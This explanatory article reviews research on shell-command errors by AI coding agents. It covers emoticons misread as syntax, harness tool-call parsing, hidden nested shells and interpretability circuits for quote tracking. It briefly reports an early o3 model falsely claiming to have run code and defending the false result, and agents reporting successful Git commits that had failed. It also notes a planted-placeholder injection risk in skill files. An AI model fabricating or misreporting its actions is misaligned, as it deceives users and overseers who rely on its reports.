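Jiang and colleagues count the three kinds of wrong code as confusion, which gives an average confusion rate of 38.6% across six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 34.2%, and GLM-4.6 the highest, 43.8%. The other four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder. About 91% of the confused responses contained valid code.

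### How much of this did the emoticons cause?

The paper reports no results for the same requests without emoticons. This is a serious gap because the requests were deliberately hard. Jiang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet to leave out objects or refer to them indirectly, so that the emoticon would sit where a file name or other argument belonged. A model can get "delete the directory" wrong even without a tilde, especially with no earlier conversation. The paper counts any response that differed in effect from the reference answer as confusion, whatever the cause.

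Some of the errors clearly come from the emoticons. In one conversation, after checking that no container depended on a certain Docker image, the user asked the model to remove it and added `!o~o!`. Three models wrote `docker rmi !o~o!`, which tries to remove an image of that name. But 38.6% is closer to an upper limit on how often emoticons caused errors in this dataset. It also doesn't estimate the rate for people who end ordinary requests with a smiley, because the researchers chose both the emoticons and the wording to cause errors.

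The control would run the 263 templates without emoticons, five times on each of the six models. That would take 7,890 responses, 7% of the original number. The whole study cost about $500 in API fees, so the control would be cheap. The study's data and code are public, and there does not seem to be a replication on newer models yet.

### Valid code is not always a silent failure

Jiang and colleagues call the wrong but valid responses "silent failures". However, they labelled the responses using syntax checks and a judge model, without running the commands, and some of their examples would produce visible errors. Docker does not allow exclamation marks or tildes in image names, so it would reject `docker rmi !o~o!` and leave every image in place.

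In another example, the user asks the model to remove a folder called `.cache_temp` and adds the emoticon `*-)`. Three models worked the emoticon into the command in different ways:

| Model | Command | What Bash does |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | `rm -rf .cache_temp *-` | Deletes the folder and anything whose name ends in a hyphen |
| GPT-4.1 mini | `rm -rf .cache_temp*-)` | Reports a syntax error and deletes nothing |
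| Claude Haiku 4.5 | `rm -rf .cache_temp *-\)` | Deletes the folder and anything whose name ends in `-)` |

To show the danger, Jiang and colleagues imagine that the same directory also contains `backup-2024)`, `config-)`, `log-2024-12-25)` and `recovery-)`. They warn that GLM's command could delete the first three. But none of those names ends in a hyphen, so GLM's command would delete only the folder the user wanted gone. They consider Claude's command less risky because it escapes the bracket. The asterisk is still a wildcard, though, so this is the command that would delete `config-)` and `recovery-)`. (The paper also prints Claude's command once without the asterisk. In that form, `rm` would reject the last argument as an unknown option.)

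If researchers can misjudge what such commands do, so can a judge model. A human check of 100 responses agreed closely with the automatic labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people and models may misread commands in the same way, so running the commands in a disposable environment would have been a better test.

The syntax check may also have counted some sensible questions as executable errors, depending on how the software picked out code. The software looked for a request for clarification only if it found no valid code in the response. But a Bash parser accepts many short English sentences as valid code, such as "Which folder do you mean?", because it treats the first word as a command and the rest as arguments.

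Some of these errors are silent and harmful. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini was asked to remove `.cache_temp`, and the prompt contained an emoticon that began with an asterisk. The model wrote `rm -rf .cache_temp*`, which also deletes files such as `.cache_temp_backup` without raising an error.

### Scenarios, context and clarifying questions

Jiang and colleagues report that file deletion was the most error-prone scenario, with "confusion rates" from 14.8% to 18.6% depending on the model. Blocks of commands in YAML, a format for configuration files, came next at 13.2% to 16.4%. These figures must be shares of all confused responses rather than rates, because the overall average of 38.6% would be impossible if the worst scenario reached only 18.6%. The shares therefore depend on how many cases each scenario had.

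The paper does not give the number of responses per scenario, but the scenarios must have differed greatly in size. If all 21 were the same size, each would have about 5,370 responses, yet file deletion produced more than 6,400 confused responses alone, even at the lowest reported share. The conclusion that the risk is highest where the damage would be worst may therefore partly reflect what was in the dataset. In the prompting test below, which used ten prompts from every scenario, average confusion was slightly higher than in the full dataset. That would be surprising if the largest scenarios also had the highest rates of confusion, although the sample is small.

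The figures for conversation type have the same problem. They range across models from 43.2% to 49.1% for single messages, 27.1% to 31.6% for conversations with unrelated history, and 22.4% to 26.2% for conversations with earlier technical use of the symbol. For each model, the three figures add up to about 100%. If each type made up a third of the cases, the actual rates would be roughly 53%, 34% and 28%, but the paper does not report the group sizes.

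Context probably did help. At most 105 of the 263 templates (40%) were single messages, yet these produced more than 40% of the confusion for every model. The reason is less clear. The researchers suggest that once a model has seen `~` used as a path, it notices that a tilde at the end of a friendly sentence is something else. A simpler possibility is that the earlier messages name the thing to be deleted, so the model doesn't need to infer the target from the emoticon.

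They also attribute the better results of Claude and Qwen largely to asking for clarification. This explains at most half of Claude's advantage, because its confusion rate was 4.4 points below the average, while only about 2% of its responses were recognised as clarification requests (389 of the 486 across all models). It hardly explains Qwen's results, since the other five models together produced only 97 such requests. The base prompt probably discouraged them by asking for minimal answers, preferably executable, with no extra text.

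### Agents and prompting

Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents would correct these errors by giving 105 prompts that had already confused GPT-4.1 mini, five from each scenario, to agents built on the same model. The prompts still led to wrong or unsafe behaviour in 80 cases (76.2%) with the LangChain framework and in 71 (67.6%) with the CAMEL framework. In the `.cache_temp*` example, the CAMEL agent explained that `-r` was needed in case `.cache_temp*` included directories, so it was treating the wildcard as part of the request.

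These percentages don't measure how often agents are confused in general, because all the prompts were known failures. They also don't show whether the agent frameworks helped. The model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 105 prompts would probably have succeeded on a second try without any framework, and the paper includes no such retest.

The researchers then tried three prompt changes on a subset of 210 cases. The first added "Let's think step by step". The second, ReAct, had the model separate its written thoughts from its actions. The third added a warning that the user often writes emoticons, which the model should be careful not to mistake for operators, arguments or code. The last column is the unweighted average of the six models.

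| Prompt | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen | GLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 39.2% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Step by step | 38.8% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 40.5% | 43.3% | 48.9% | 42.2% |
| ReAct | 39.3% | 42.4% | 36.3% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 41.6% |
| Warning | 38.6% | 42.5% | 35.2% | 39.8% | 40.7% | 52.6% | 41.6% |

The warning lowered confusion for four models and raised it for Claude and GLM. On average it changed confusion by less than half a point, and with 210 cases, even the larger changes for individual models could be due to chance. The step-by-step test was rather unfair to the method, since it added the request to a system prompt that included an instruction not to write anything extra.

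The warning may have failed because models misread emoticons even when told to expect them, which would matter for whether these errors are slips. Or many of the errors may have come from the vague requests, and a warning about emoticons could not have prevented those. Without the missing control, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Instruction files that a harness executes

A harness can also turn prose into commands before the model is involved, as Claude Code does with command placeholders in skill files. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes this as preprocessing, not something Claude executes.

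The documented case is the brandonwie.dev skill file, where the shell tried to run part of a symbol key as commands. The skill carried on after two errors, so the fault was only a nuisance, though the author took an hour to trace it. The errors appeared only because no programs called "fixed" or "3." existed, and the shell would have run the words if they had matched real commands.

A fault in Claude Code 2.1.42 supports the idea that the software once used a looser placeholder rule. If one piece of inline code ended in two exclamation marks and another followed on the same line, the harness ran the ordinary words between them as a command. The file here had a single exclamation mark and a line break, so the two cases are similar but not identical.

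According to Anthropic, the harness scans a skill file for placeholders only once and does not scan the output it inserts. Otherwise, if a skill fetched comments on a pull request, a stranger could put a placeholder in a comment and have its command run. Administrators can turn off these commands for users' and projects' own skills, and the model then receives a short notice in place of the output.

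### How a harness separates calls from prose

For a tool call to work, the harness has to recognise it as one. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because engineers have documented how this goes wrong. Many companies offer the model through their own servers, often using vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the steps:

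1. A chat template combines the conversation into one long text. Special markers separate the messages, and the last of them open the model's turn.
2. To call a tool, the model writes a marker that opens a section for tool calls, another that begins the call, and an ID such as `functions.search:2`. After a further marker come the arguments.
3. A parser finds these markers, takes the tool's name from the ID and passes the call on separately from the prose. The server also gives a reason why the reply ended: "tool_calls" if the model called a tool, or usually "stop" if it simply finished writing.

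If a model writes `{"command": "git commit -F message.txt"}` in its reply instead of sending it as a tool call, the harness treats it as text and doesn't run Git. A reply without a tool call also normally ends the model's turn, so the agent stops and waits for the user.

An engineer writing for vLLM sent 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2 through vLLM 0.11.0 and got 218 valid tool calls. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 on the same benchmark. The engineer found three causes:

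- **The prompt did not open the model's turn.** For security reasons, vLLM passed only explicitly declared settings to the chat template. The setting that adds the opening markers wasn't among them, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The model then continued the conversation as plain text, with no structured reply at all. This caused most of the failures.
- **An empty message turned into visible code.** Where an earlier message had no text, vLLM replaced the empty string with a small data structure. The template expected a string and printed the structure into the prompt, brackets and all, as if someone had written it.
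- **The parser rejected usable calls.** The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`, often after seeing IDs from another system earlier in the conversation. The parser looked for the full stop, failed to find it and discarded the whole call.

In the third case the model had called the tool, and the call failed to run only because the parser was too strict. In the output, this looks much like a model that never made the call. After the fixes, valid calls rose to 1,007, and another 318 attempts failed validation. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request.

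### How often calls go missing

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* benchmark sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. Its main score, an F1 score, measures whether the provider and Moonshot's service call tools on the same requests. It equals twice the number of requests on which both made a call, divided by the total number of calls from the two services. A separate score measures how many calls had the required structure.

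These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of the model, Kimi K2 0905, from tests on 15 November 2025:

| Provider | Agreement with Moonshot | Replies with a call | Calls with valid structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

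When Moonshot AI ran its own service several times, the runs agreed with each other only about 84% of the time because the model's output is partly random, so an agreement of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the calls went missing. Nebius's score is well below 84%, and implies that it called a tool on about 485 (38%) of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot's service did.

An agent can also make the opposite error, calling a tool when it should answer in prose. With a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the provider Chutes returned a tool call for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's service did so for 1,958. Most of the extra calls came on requests that Moonshot's service had answered in prose.

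The verifier compares only the reasons why replies ended, so these figures don't separate tool calls written as text from replies in which the model never tried to call a tool. They do show that the same model can behave very differently depending on the software that serves it. Moonshot AI has an interest in the comparison because it competes with these providers, and its announcement, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), promotes its own API as well as the benchmark. Still, the vLLM engineer's results support the main point, and that engineer was trying to make a competing way of running the model work.

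Comparable figures for current frontier models do not seem to exist. To produce them, a developer would have to search replies for text that looks like calls, then decide which of it should have been issued as calls. That decision is hard because an agent may include a command in its reply only to explain it.

### Actions claimed but never performed

Sometimes the model reports an action as done without writing a call. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often said it had run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it said it had used Python to find a prime number. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model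 blamed a copying error.

Norman collected similar errors in people, which he described as confusing thoughts with deeds. One person thought of asking someone to make more coffee, never said it aloud, and later complained that there was none. Another made a typing error, thought of the `@` character that would delete the line, but kept typing without entering it, so the computer returned an error message. In Norman's explanation, something active in memory takes the place of the act.

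An agent can be in a similar position when a call never reaches a tool. The conversation then contains the text of the call, or a sentence such as "I'll run the tests now", and the model may later treat it as a record of something that happened. The comparison doesn't fit the o3 cases very well, because o3 had no way of running the code, whereas the person who wanted coffee could have asked for it.

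In a closer example from Norman, pressing the "break" key on one computer system ended a program and made a `%` sign appear on the screen. Several students who wanted to end a program typed `%` instead. They produced the visible result of the action without performing it, much as o3 produced the kind of answer that running code would have given. The program kept running, which revealed the students' error, but an invented result in a chat looks like a real one. When the user challenged the prime number, o3 defended it with a second invention.

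Norman thought failures to act were harder to detect than wrong actions, because when someone forgets both the intention and the act, little is left to alert them or an onlooker to the error. An agent's harness can log every call it runs. If the agent claims to have run the tests and the log contains no such call, the claim is false, but a user who reads only the final reply will not know that.

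## When a second parser is hidden from the model

Even a complete log of tool calls may not show what ran, because some harnesses pass the model's command through an extra shell that changes it before it runs. The QuoteBench experiments by Li and colleagues measure how much damage this does and how much of it models can prevent when the shell isn't hidden from them.

### The tasks

QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, renaming files in bulk, counting lines that match a pattern and making a Git commit. Each family has one ordinary task and three with awkward text, for example mixed quotation marks or a file name that starts with a dash. The model gets one attempt, a single Bash command that the test software runs in a fresh folder.

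A checker then compares the final state with the target, down to the exact bytes of a file or the exact arguments a program received. Any command that produces the target state passes, unless it also leaves an extra file behind. To test the checkers, the researchers damaged correct results in 197 ways, such as flipping a single byte, and the checkers rejected every damaged result.

Exit codes would have been an unreliable way to detect failed commands. In a separate set of runs without the extra shell, 23% to 47% of failed commands returned an exit code of zero, depending on how the model sent the command and which version of the standard Unix tools ran it.

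### Four combinations

The researchers varied two things independently, one of which was the prompt. In the raw version, the model is told that its reply goes to `bash -c` exactly as written. In the disclosed version, it is told that its reply R will first be placed inside double quotes in an outer command, `bash -c "R"`. The two prompts differ only in this sentence, which contains no advice about quoting.

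The other was how the software actually handled the reply. It either ran the reply directly or pasted it unescaped into `bash -c "R"`, so an outer Bash processed the text before an inner one ran it.

Suppose the task is to write `$5` to a file. (This example isn't from the benchmark, but it is small enough to follow by hand.) A model that expects its reply to run directly might write:

```
printf '%s\n' '$5' > out.txt
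```

Run directly, this works, because the single quotes protect the dollar sign. With the extra shell, the outer Bash receives this:

```
bash -c "printf '%s\n' '$5' > out.txt"
```

As in the `ssh` example with the heredoc, the single quotes don't stop the outer Bash from expanding `$5`, because they are inside double quotes. The outer Bash reads `$5` as the fifth argument of the current script. There is no fifth argument, so it inserts nothing, and the inner Bash writes an empty line to the file. Neither shell reports an error.

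A model that knows about the outer shell can add a backslash:

```
printf '%s\n' '\$5' > out.txt
```

Now the outer Bash turns `\$` into `$` and passes the original, correct command to the inner Bash. But if this version runs directly, nothing removes the backslash, and it ends up in the file.

Li and colleagues label each of the four combinations with two letters, the first for the prompt and the second for how the reply ran. R means raw, and N means nested (inside the extra shell).

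| Cell | What the model expects | What happens | Reply | Content of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Direct execution | Direct execution | `'$5'` | `$5` (correct) |
| RN | Direct execution | Extra shell | `'$5'` | An empty line |
| NR | Extra shell | Direct execution | `'\$5'` | `\$5` |
| NN | Extra shell | Extra shell | `'\$5'` | `$5` (correct) |

Some commands work in every cell. For example, `printf '\0445\n' > out.txt` writes `$5` each time because the dollar sign is written as a character code, so the outer Bash has nothing to expand. But the benchmark doesn't require portable commands, and few people would write this one without a special reason.

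An ordinary evaluation would compare only RR and NN, the two cells in which the prompt is accurate. The difference between their pass rates is the matched gap. With RN, the researchers can split it in two:

NN − RR = (RN − RR) + (NN − RN)

The first bracket is the transport damage. It compares the same replies with and without the extra shell, so only the shell can explain the difference. The second bracket is the compensation. It compares replies written with and without knowledge of the extra shell, when both go through that shell. The equation is trivial, since RN cancels out, but it is useful because RN is easy to measure by replaying stored replies, without calling the model again.

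### Results for eight models

The researchers queried eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) on 31 July 2026, without specifying a reasoning effort. The four cell columns give the number of tasks passed out of 56. Damage, compensation and the matched gap are in percentage points.

| Model | RR | RN | Damage | NN | Compensation | Matched gap | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
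| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 | 17 | −64.3 | 51 | +60.7 | −3.6 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 16 | −71.4 | 50 | +60.7 | −10.7 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 17 | −66.1 | 50 | +58.9 | −7.1 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 14 | −73.2 | 45 | +55.4 | −17.9 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 16 | −67.9 | 33 | +30.4 | −37.5 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 15 | −64.3 | 32 | +30.4 | −33.9 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 17 | −55.4 | 17 | 0.0 | −55.4 | 47 |
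| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 11 | −58.9 | 8 | −5.4 | −64.3 | 45 |

GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 tasks when its commands ran directly. The same commands passed only 17 with the extra shell, a loss of 36 tasks or 64.3 points. Once the model knew about the extra shell, it wrote new commands that passed 51, a gain of 34 tasks or 60.7 points. The extra shell therefore matters a great deal when the model doesn't know about it. Comparing only 53 with 51 would miss this effect, because the net loss is just two tasks, or 3.6 points.

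All eight models lost between 55.4 and 73.2 points to the extra shell. Of the 448 replies, 415 were correct when run directly, but only 123 of those still worked inside the outer command. Escaping each reply before inserting it eliminated the loss, so the missing escaping was the whole cause.

The damage is a poor measure of a model's skill. A correct command written for direct execution should break if it contains a dollar sign and then passes through an extra pair of double quotes. GPT-5.5 lost more than Qwen partly because it started with more correct commands. ShellCheck, a program that looks for common mistakes in shell commands, flagged only about a third of the commands that failed solely because of the extra shell. Most of the others contained none of the mistakes it looks for.

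The models also lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, or four to eight tasks each, on the 14 ordinary tasks, which don't involve awkward text. Everyday commands often contain characters that double quotes affect. For example, `awk '{print $2}'` prints the second column of a table, but in RN the outer Bash removes `$2`, so the command prints whole lines.

The models differ mainly in how well they compensate for the extra shell. Six recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points, while Qwen recovered nothing and Flash-Lite did slightly worse than before. These differences can change which model looks best. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat GPT-5.6-sol by one task when commands ran directly, but trailed it by 18 tasks when both knew about the extra shell and had to write for it. This is the only clear reversal among the eight models, since the other four reversals depend on a one-task margin.

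Compensation is measured less certainly than damage because it requires a new reply from the model, and replies vary from run to run. The researchers collected two more replies per task and prompt. The compensation never changed sign, though for Opus 4.8 it varied by 12.5 points. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with awkward text, all unpublished so that the models could not have seen them in training. Both models passed 92.9% of these directly and less than 20% with the hidden shell. When told about the shell, GPT-5.6-sol passed 97.6%, but Opus 4.8 passed only 42.9%.

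### Do models adapt to the shell described in the prompt?

The NR column is evidence against the idea that models do better in NN just because a mention of quoting makes them more careful in general. When run directly, the commands written by the six models that compensated did 28.6 to 64.3 points worse than those models' original commands, as expected if the models had added backslashes that only an outer shell would remove. Qwen and Flash-Lite, by contrast, did about as well in NR as in RR.

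In a further, more direct test, the researchers told each model whether its reply would go inside double or single quotes, then ran every reply inside both. Single quotes need a different precaution because any single quote in the reply ends the string early. If the original `$5` command goes inside `bash -c '...'`, its own quotes close the outer ones, and the file ends up containing only the letter "n".

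The table shows the number of tasks passed out of 56.

| Model | Expects double, gets double | Expects double, gets single | Expects single, gets single | Expects single, gets double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54 | 7 | 53 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 8 | 45 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 11 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 11 | 23 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 13 | 20 | 11 |
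| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 19 | 9 | 19 |

The top three models clearly tailored their replies to the kind of quotation mark described in the prompt. General caution would have helped with both kinds, but most of their replies failed with the other kind.

Qwen passed 17 tasks with double quotes and 11 with single quotes, regardless of which kind it expected. This is consistent with the sentence in the prompt having no effect on it. Surprisingly, Flash-Lite did better with the kind of quotes it did not expect. It may have copied the quotation mark mentioned in the prompt, which is the worse choice in each case, but Li and colleagues don't examine this.

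Disclosure also helped more with some tasks than others. Models recovered about 50 points when writing JSON and 47 when replacing text with `sed`, where the awkward characters are part of the text in the instruction. They recovered only about 16 points when counting matches with `grep`, and lost 12.5 when finding files by pattern. In those two tasks, the model has to notice a danger in the command's own syntax that the instruction doesn't state.

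### Real ssh connections and JSON

The extra shell in QuoteBench is artificial, but `ssh server "..."` creates the same situation. When the researchers sent the stored raw replies through a real ssh connection from a machine to itself, the damage was identical for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also replayed the disclosed replies of six models, and the compensation was identical for five and differed by two tasks for Flash-Lite.

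This agreement is reassuring but not very surprising, because in both cases a Bash process expands the text inside double quotes and a second shell runs the result. The replay shows that the artificial setup behaves like a real one, but it does not measure how often agents encounter such a setup.

The same method works for parsers that aren't shells. The researchers pasted the raw replies of six models into a JSON string without escaping them, then decoded the JSON and ran the result. The models' scores fell by 51.8 to 66.1 points, about as much as with the extra shell, and many replies made the JSON invalid. Scores did not fall when a standard JSON library did the encoding.

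JSON and Bash break different commands. The `$5` command still works after the careless JSON step because a dollar sign has no special meaning in JSON. The `\n` becomes a real line break, which `printf` outputs correctly. A command containing a double quote would fail. Harnesses normally use a library for this step, so the JSON result mainly illustrates a programming error that a harness developer could make.

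### Misread modes and hidden modes

In NN, the prompt describes the extra shell accurately. If a model fails there on a task it can otherwise do, it has missed or mishandled a mode that the prompt described. In RN, the model is falsely told that its command will run exactly as written. The command still fits the definition of a mode error, since it would have been right in the other mode, but the model had no way to know that the prompt described the wrong mode. Across the eight models, 325 of 448 replies failed in RN and 162 in NN, so there were roughly half as many failures when the prompt was accurate.

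Five of the public bug reports in the researchers' survey involved a second shell. In all five, the model had written the command itself, so it presumably wrote the `ssh` or the inner `bash -c` too. The second parser was visible, so these reports are more like failures in NN, and the large losses in RN don't explain them.

Aviation researchers dealt with a similar problem in the early 1990s. Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, that the classic idea of mode error was too narrow for automated cockpits. They later published the argument as an article, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Earlier research on mode error covered devices such as word processors, which react only to the user. An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Pilots therefore need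 what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

One of their examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. In that phase of flight, this also switches the autopilot to open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not expect a mode change and so may not have been watching the display that showed it. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

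Sarter and Woods attribute such problems to pilots' faulty mental models of the automation and to displays that make its state hard to read. In their simulator study of 20 airline pilots, 13 did not realise during an aborted take-off that an automatic system was controlling the thrust. A few could describe the settings correctly afterward, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time, which resembles a failure in NN. The problem of hard-to-read displays is closer to RN, although even a confusing cockpit display contains the true mode somewhere, and the raw prompt in RN does not.

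Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, came closer to reproducing RN with people. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator at MIT and called out their autopilot settings to an experimenter acting as co-pilot, who entered them. On the fourth approach, the pilot asked for a descent angle as usual, but the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed mode, the error suspected at Strasbourg. The aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet per minute.

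One pilot noticed at once and asked for the right mode. Another took control at a safe height. Six took control only at about 500 feet above the ground, which was probably too late, and four did not act before the aircraft crashed.

As in RN, the instruction was correct and someone else changed how the system would interpret it. But here two displays showed the true mode the whole time. Only two of the twelve pilots noticed it, and only after they had acted. All of them noticed the fast descent, and some tried to correct it by asking for speed brakes or a shallower angle, which made sense only in the mode they believed they were in.

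The pilots were new to this autopilot panel, and Johnson and Pritchett had misled them about the purpose of the study so that they would concentrate on looking for the runway. An experienced crew would probably have done better. Even so, the experiment suggests that displaying the true mode is not enough when people have no reason to doubt the instruction they gave.

### How often harnesses change commands

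QuoteBench doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers built the 14 families around known failures, so an average over them is not an error rate for ordinary work. The tasks also allow only one attempt, while a real agent can often look at the result and try again. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may compensate better. Even among the models tested, three passed all 56 tasks in NN at their best reasoning settings.

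Ordinary tool calls seem to do little harm by themselves. In another part of the study, six models sent their commands through their providers' shell tools, without the extra parser. They passed 85.7% to 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 95.4% to 99.3% when they replied with a plain command. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost ten points, but the other differences were under four points, and none was statistically significant.

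Two months after QuoteBench, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) published *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, a field study of 47,828 shell calls that six developers' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had made on Windows. They replayed each recorded command through the same launch steps, but put a program at the end that reported what it received instead of running it. Of the 11,982 calls with features that made them vulnerable, such as heredocs, double backslashes or great length, 1,199 (10%) arrived changed, which is about 2.5% of all calls.

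Most of the changed calls went through Claude Code's Bash tool. On Windows, Git Bash can merge pairs of backslashes into single ones and cut off very long commands. The commands that were cut off failed with an error, but 81% of the calls with merged backslashes ran without one.

On Linux, harnesses most often passed the command to Bash as a single argument, and this changed nothing in any of the recorded calls, including 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers. The text changed only when a harness did something else to it first, such as typing it into an interactive shell or adding its own escapes. Hidden parsers of this kind are therefore a problem with particular harnesses and operating systems, not with running Bash commands in general. The Windows figures come mainly from one company, and Yang and colleagues have their own repair in a commercial product, so other teams' rates could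 be quite different.

Yang and colleagues also criticise QuoteBench for examining only one step between the model and the program. Windows PowerShell 5.1, for example, can run a script as written and still lose the quotation marks when it passes an argument to another program, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. QuoteBench's replay method, which puts the command in a temporary file, skips the wrapper but not this later step. On Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, the method identified 51 of the 137 failures caused by the path between model and program. It caught all 20 that came only from the wrapper, but none of the 48 that came only from passing arguments to the program.

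Describing the path to three older open-weight models did little to help them there. On one PowerShell path, it reduced the number of tasks they passed from 104 to 85 out of 201. One model began joining commands with `&&`, which that version of PowerShell rejects. This is consistent with QuoteBench's finding that weaker models don't compensate, and it shows that a description can introduce new errors.

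When the path to the interpreter changes a command, the resulting error can also look like the model's mistake. In the developers' sessions, 426 calls failed with a syntax error from Bash or Python. In 306 of them, the agent's text was valid and the path damaged it, but the error message still referred to the agent's text. Another language model read the records of 102 failures and attributed 97 to the agent's model, although the reference labels, mostly from human reviewers, attributed 56 to the path.

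Agents draw the same wrong conclusion as some of the pilots, who adjusted an angle that the autopilot was not using. After the hidden parser changed a call, the models in these tests tended to resend or rewrite the command. In one test, 13 models had to make a Git commit through PowerShell with quotation marks in the message. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message reached the project history in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 of the other 38, the model reported success.

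## How a model keeps track of the context it is writing in

All 13 models in the Windows test wrote a correct Git command before the path to Git damaged it. Getting that far already requires a model to work out a good deal about its position in the text. Suppose an agent has written this much of a tool call and is about to mention the program `date`:

```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Fix 
```

Whether a backtick is safe here depends on several things:

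- whether the agent is inside a string (it is inside two, a Bash string within a JSON string);
- which quotation mark opened the string;
- which parser reads the text next, and which ones come after it;
- whether the text is addressed to a person or a program.

The last question has no single answer here, because Bash parses the message before people read it. A model can correctly recognize that it is writing for people and still choose characters that are wrong for Bash.

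A model has to infer what context it is writing in from earlier tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. It has no indicator like the word INSERT, which the editor vi can show at the bottom of the screen. The relevant token may be very close, like an opening quotation mark, or hundreds of lines back, like the opening marker of a long heredoc.

### How a small model closes a string

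Neural networks can learn to keep track of context without being programmed to. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) studied networks that read one character at a time and carry what they need forward in a fixed-size set of numbers. Some individual units learned to track quotes, brackets or the length of the current line, because this helps to predict the next character.

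Current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to access earlier tokens directly. At the current position, a head produces a query and compares it with a key at each earlier position. Where the two match well, the head copies a third quantity, the value, from that earlier position to the current one.

The clearest account of how a transformer tracks quotes comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights (the connections between their parts) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then froze every part that a given task did not need, which left a small circuit they could read.

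In one task, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit works like this:

1. The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, `("` or `('`. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to both tokens, so it detects quotes. Another responds positively to the double quote and negatively to the single one, so it classifies them.
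2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector's signal as its key and the classifier's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query matches the key at the opening quote. The head copies the classifier's signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes a double quote more likely, and a negative signal makes a single quote more likely.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

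This circuit addresses only the second question in the list above. The task had the model choose between two closing quotes, so the model never had to decide whether the string should end. The head's query is also constant, so it searches for an opening quote whether or not the current position is inside a string. Nothing in the circuit concerns what a backtick would do there.

Another circuit from the same work, which determines whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two, makes something closer to a mode error. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. But the average includes brackets in code comments, which Python ignores. By adding a comment with unmatched brackets, Gao and colleagues got the model to write two closing brackets where one was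 right. The average also falls as a list gets longer, so the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made that second error too.

### How far the circuit evidence reaches

Such circuits may not show what the full model does. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used the same general method on a nonsense task, where the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right. In other circuits, some nodes had a different role after pruning than they had in the full model.

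The replication did not test the quote circuit, and it set the removed parts to zero, which its author suspects is less faithful than freezing them at their average, as OpenAI did. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rest on pruning alone. They took a small, already trained ordinary model and trained a sparse model to match it, along with a translation between the two models' internal signals. When they switched the sparse model's quote signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quote.

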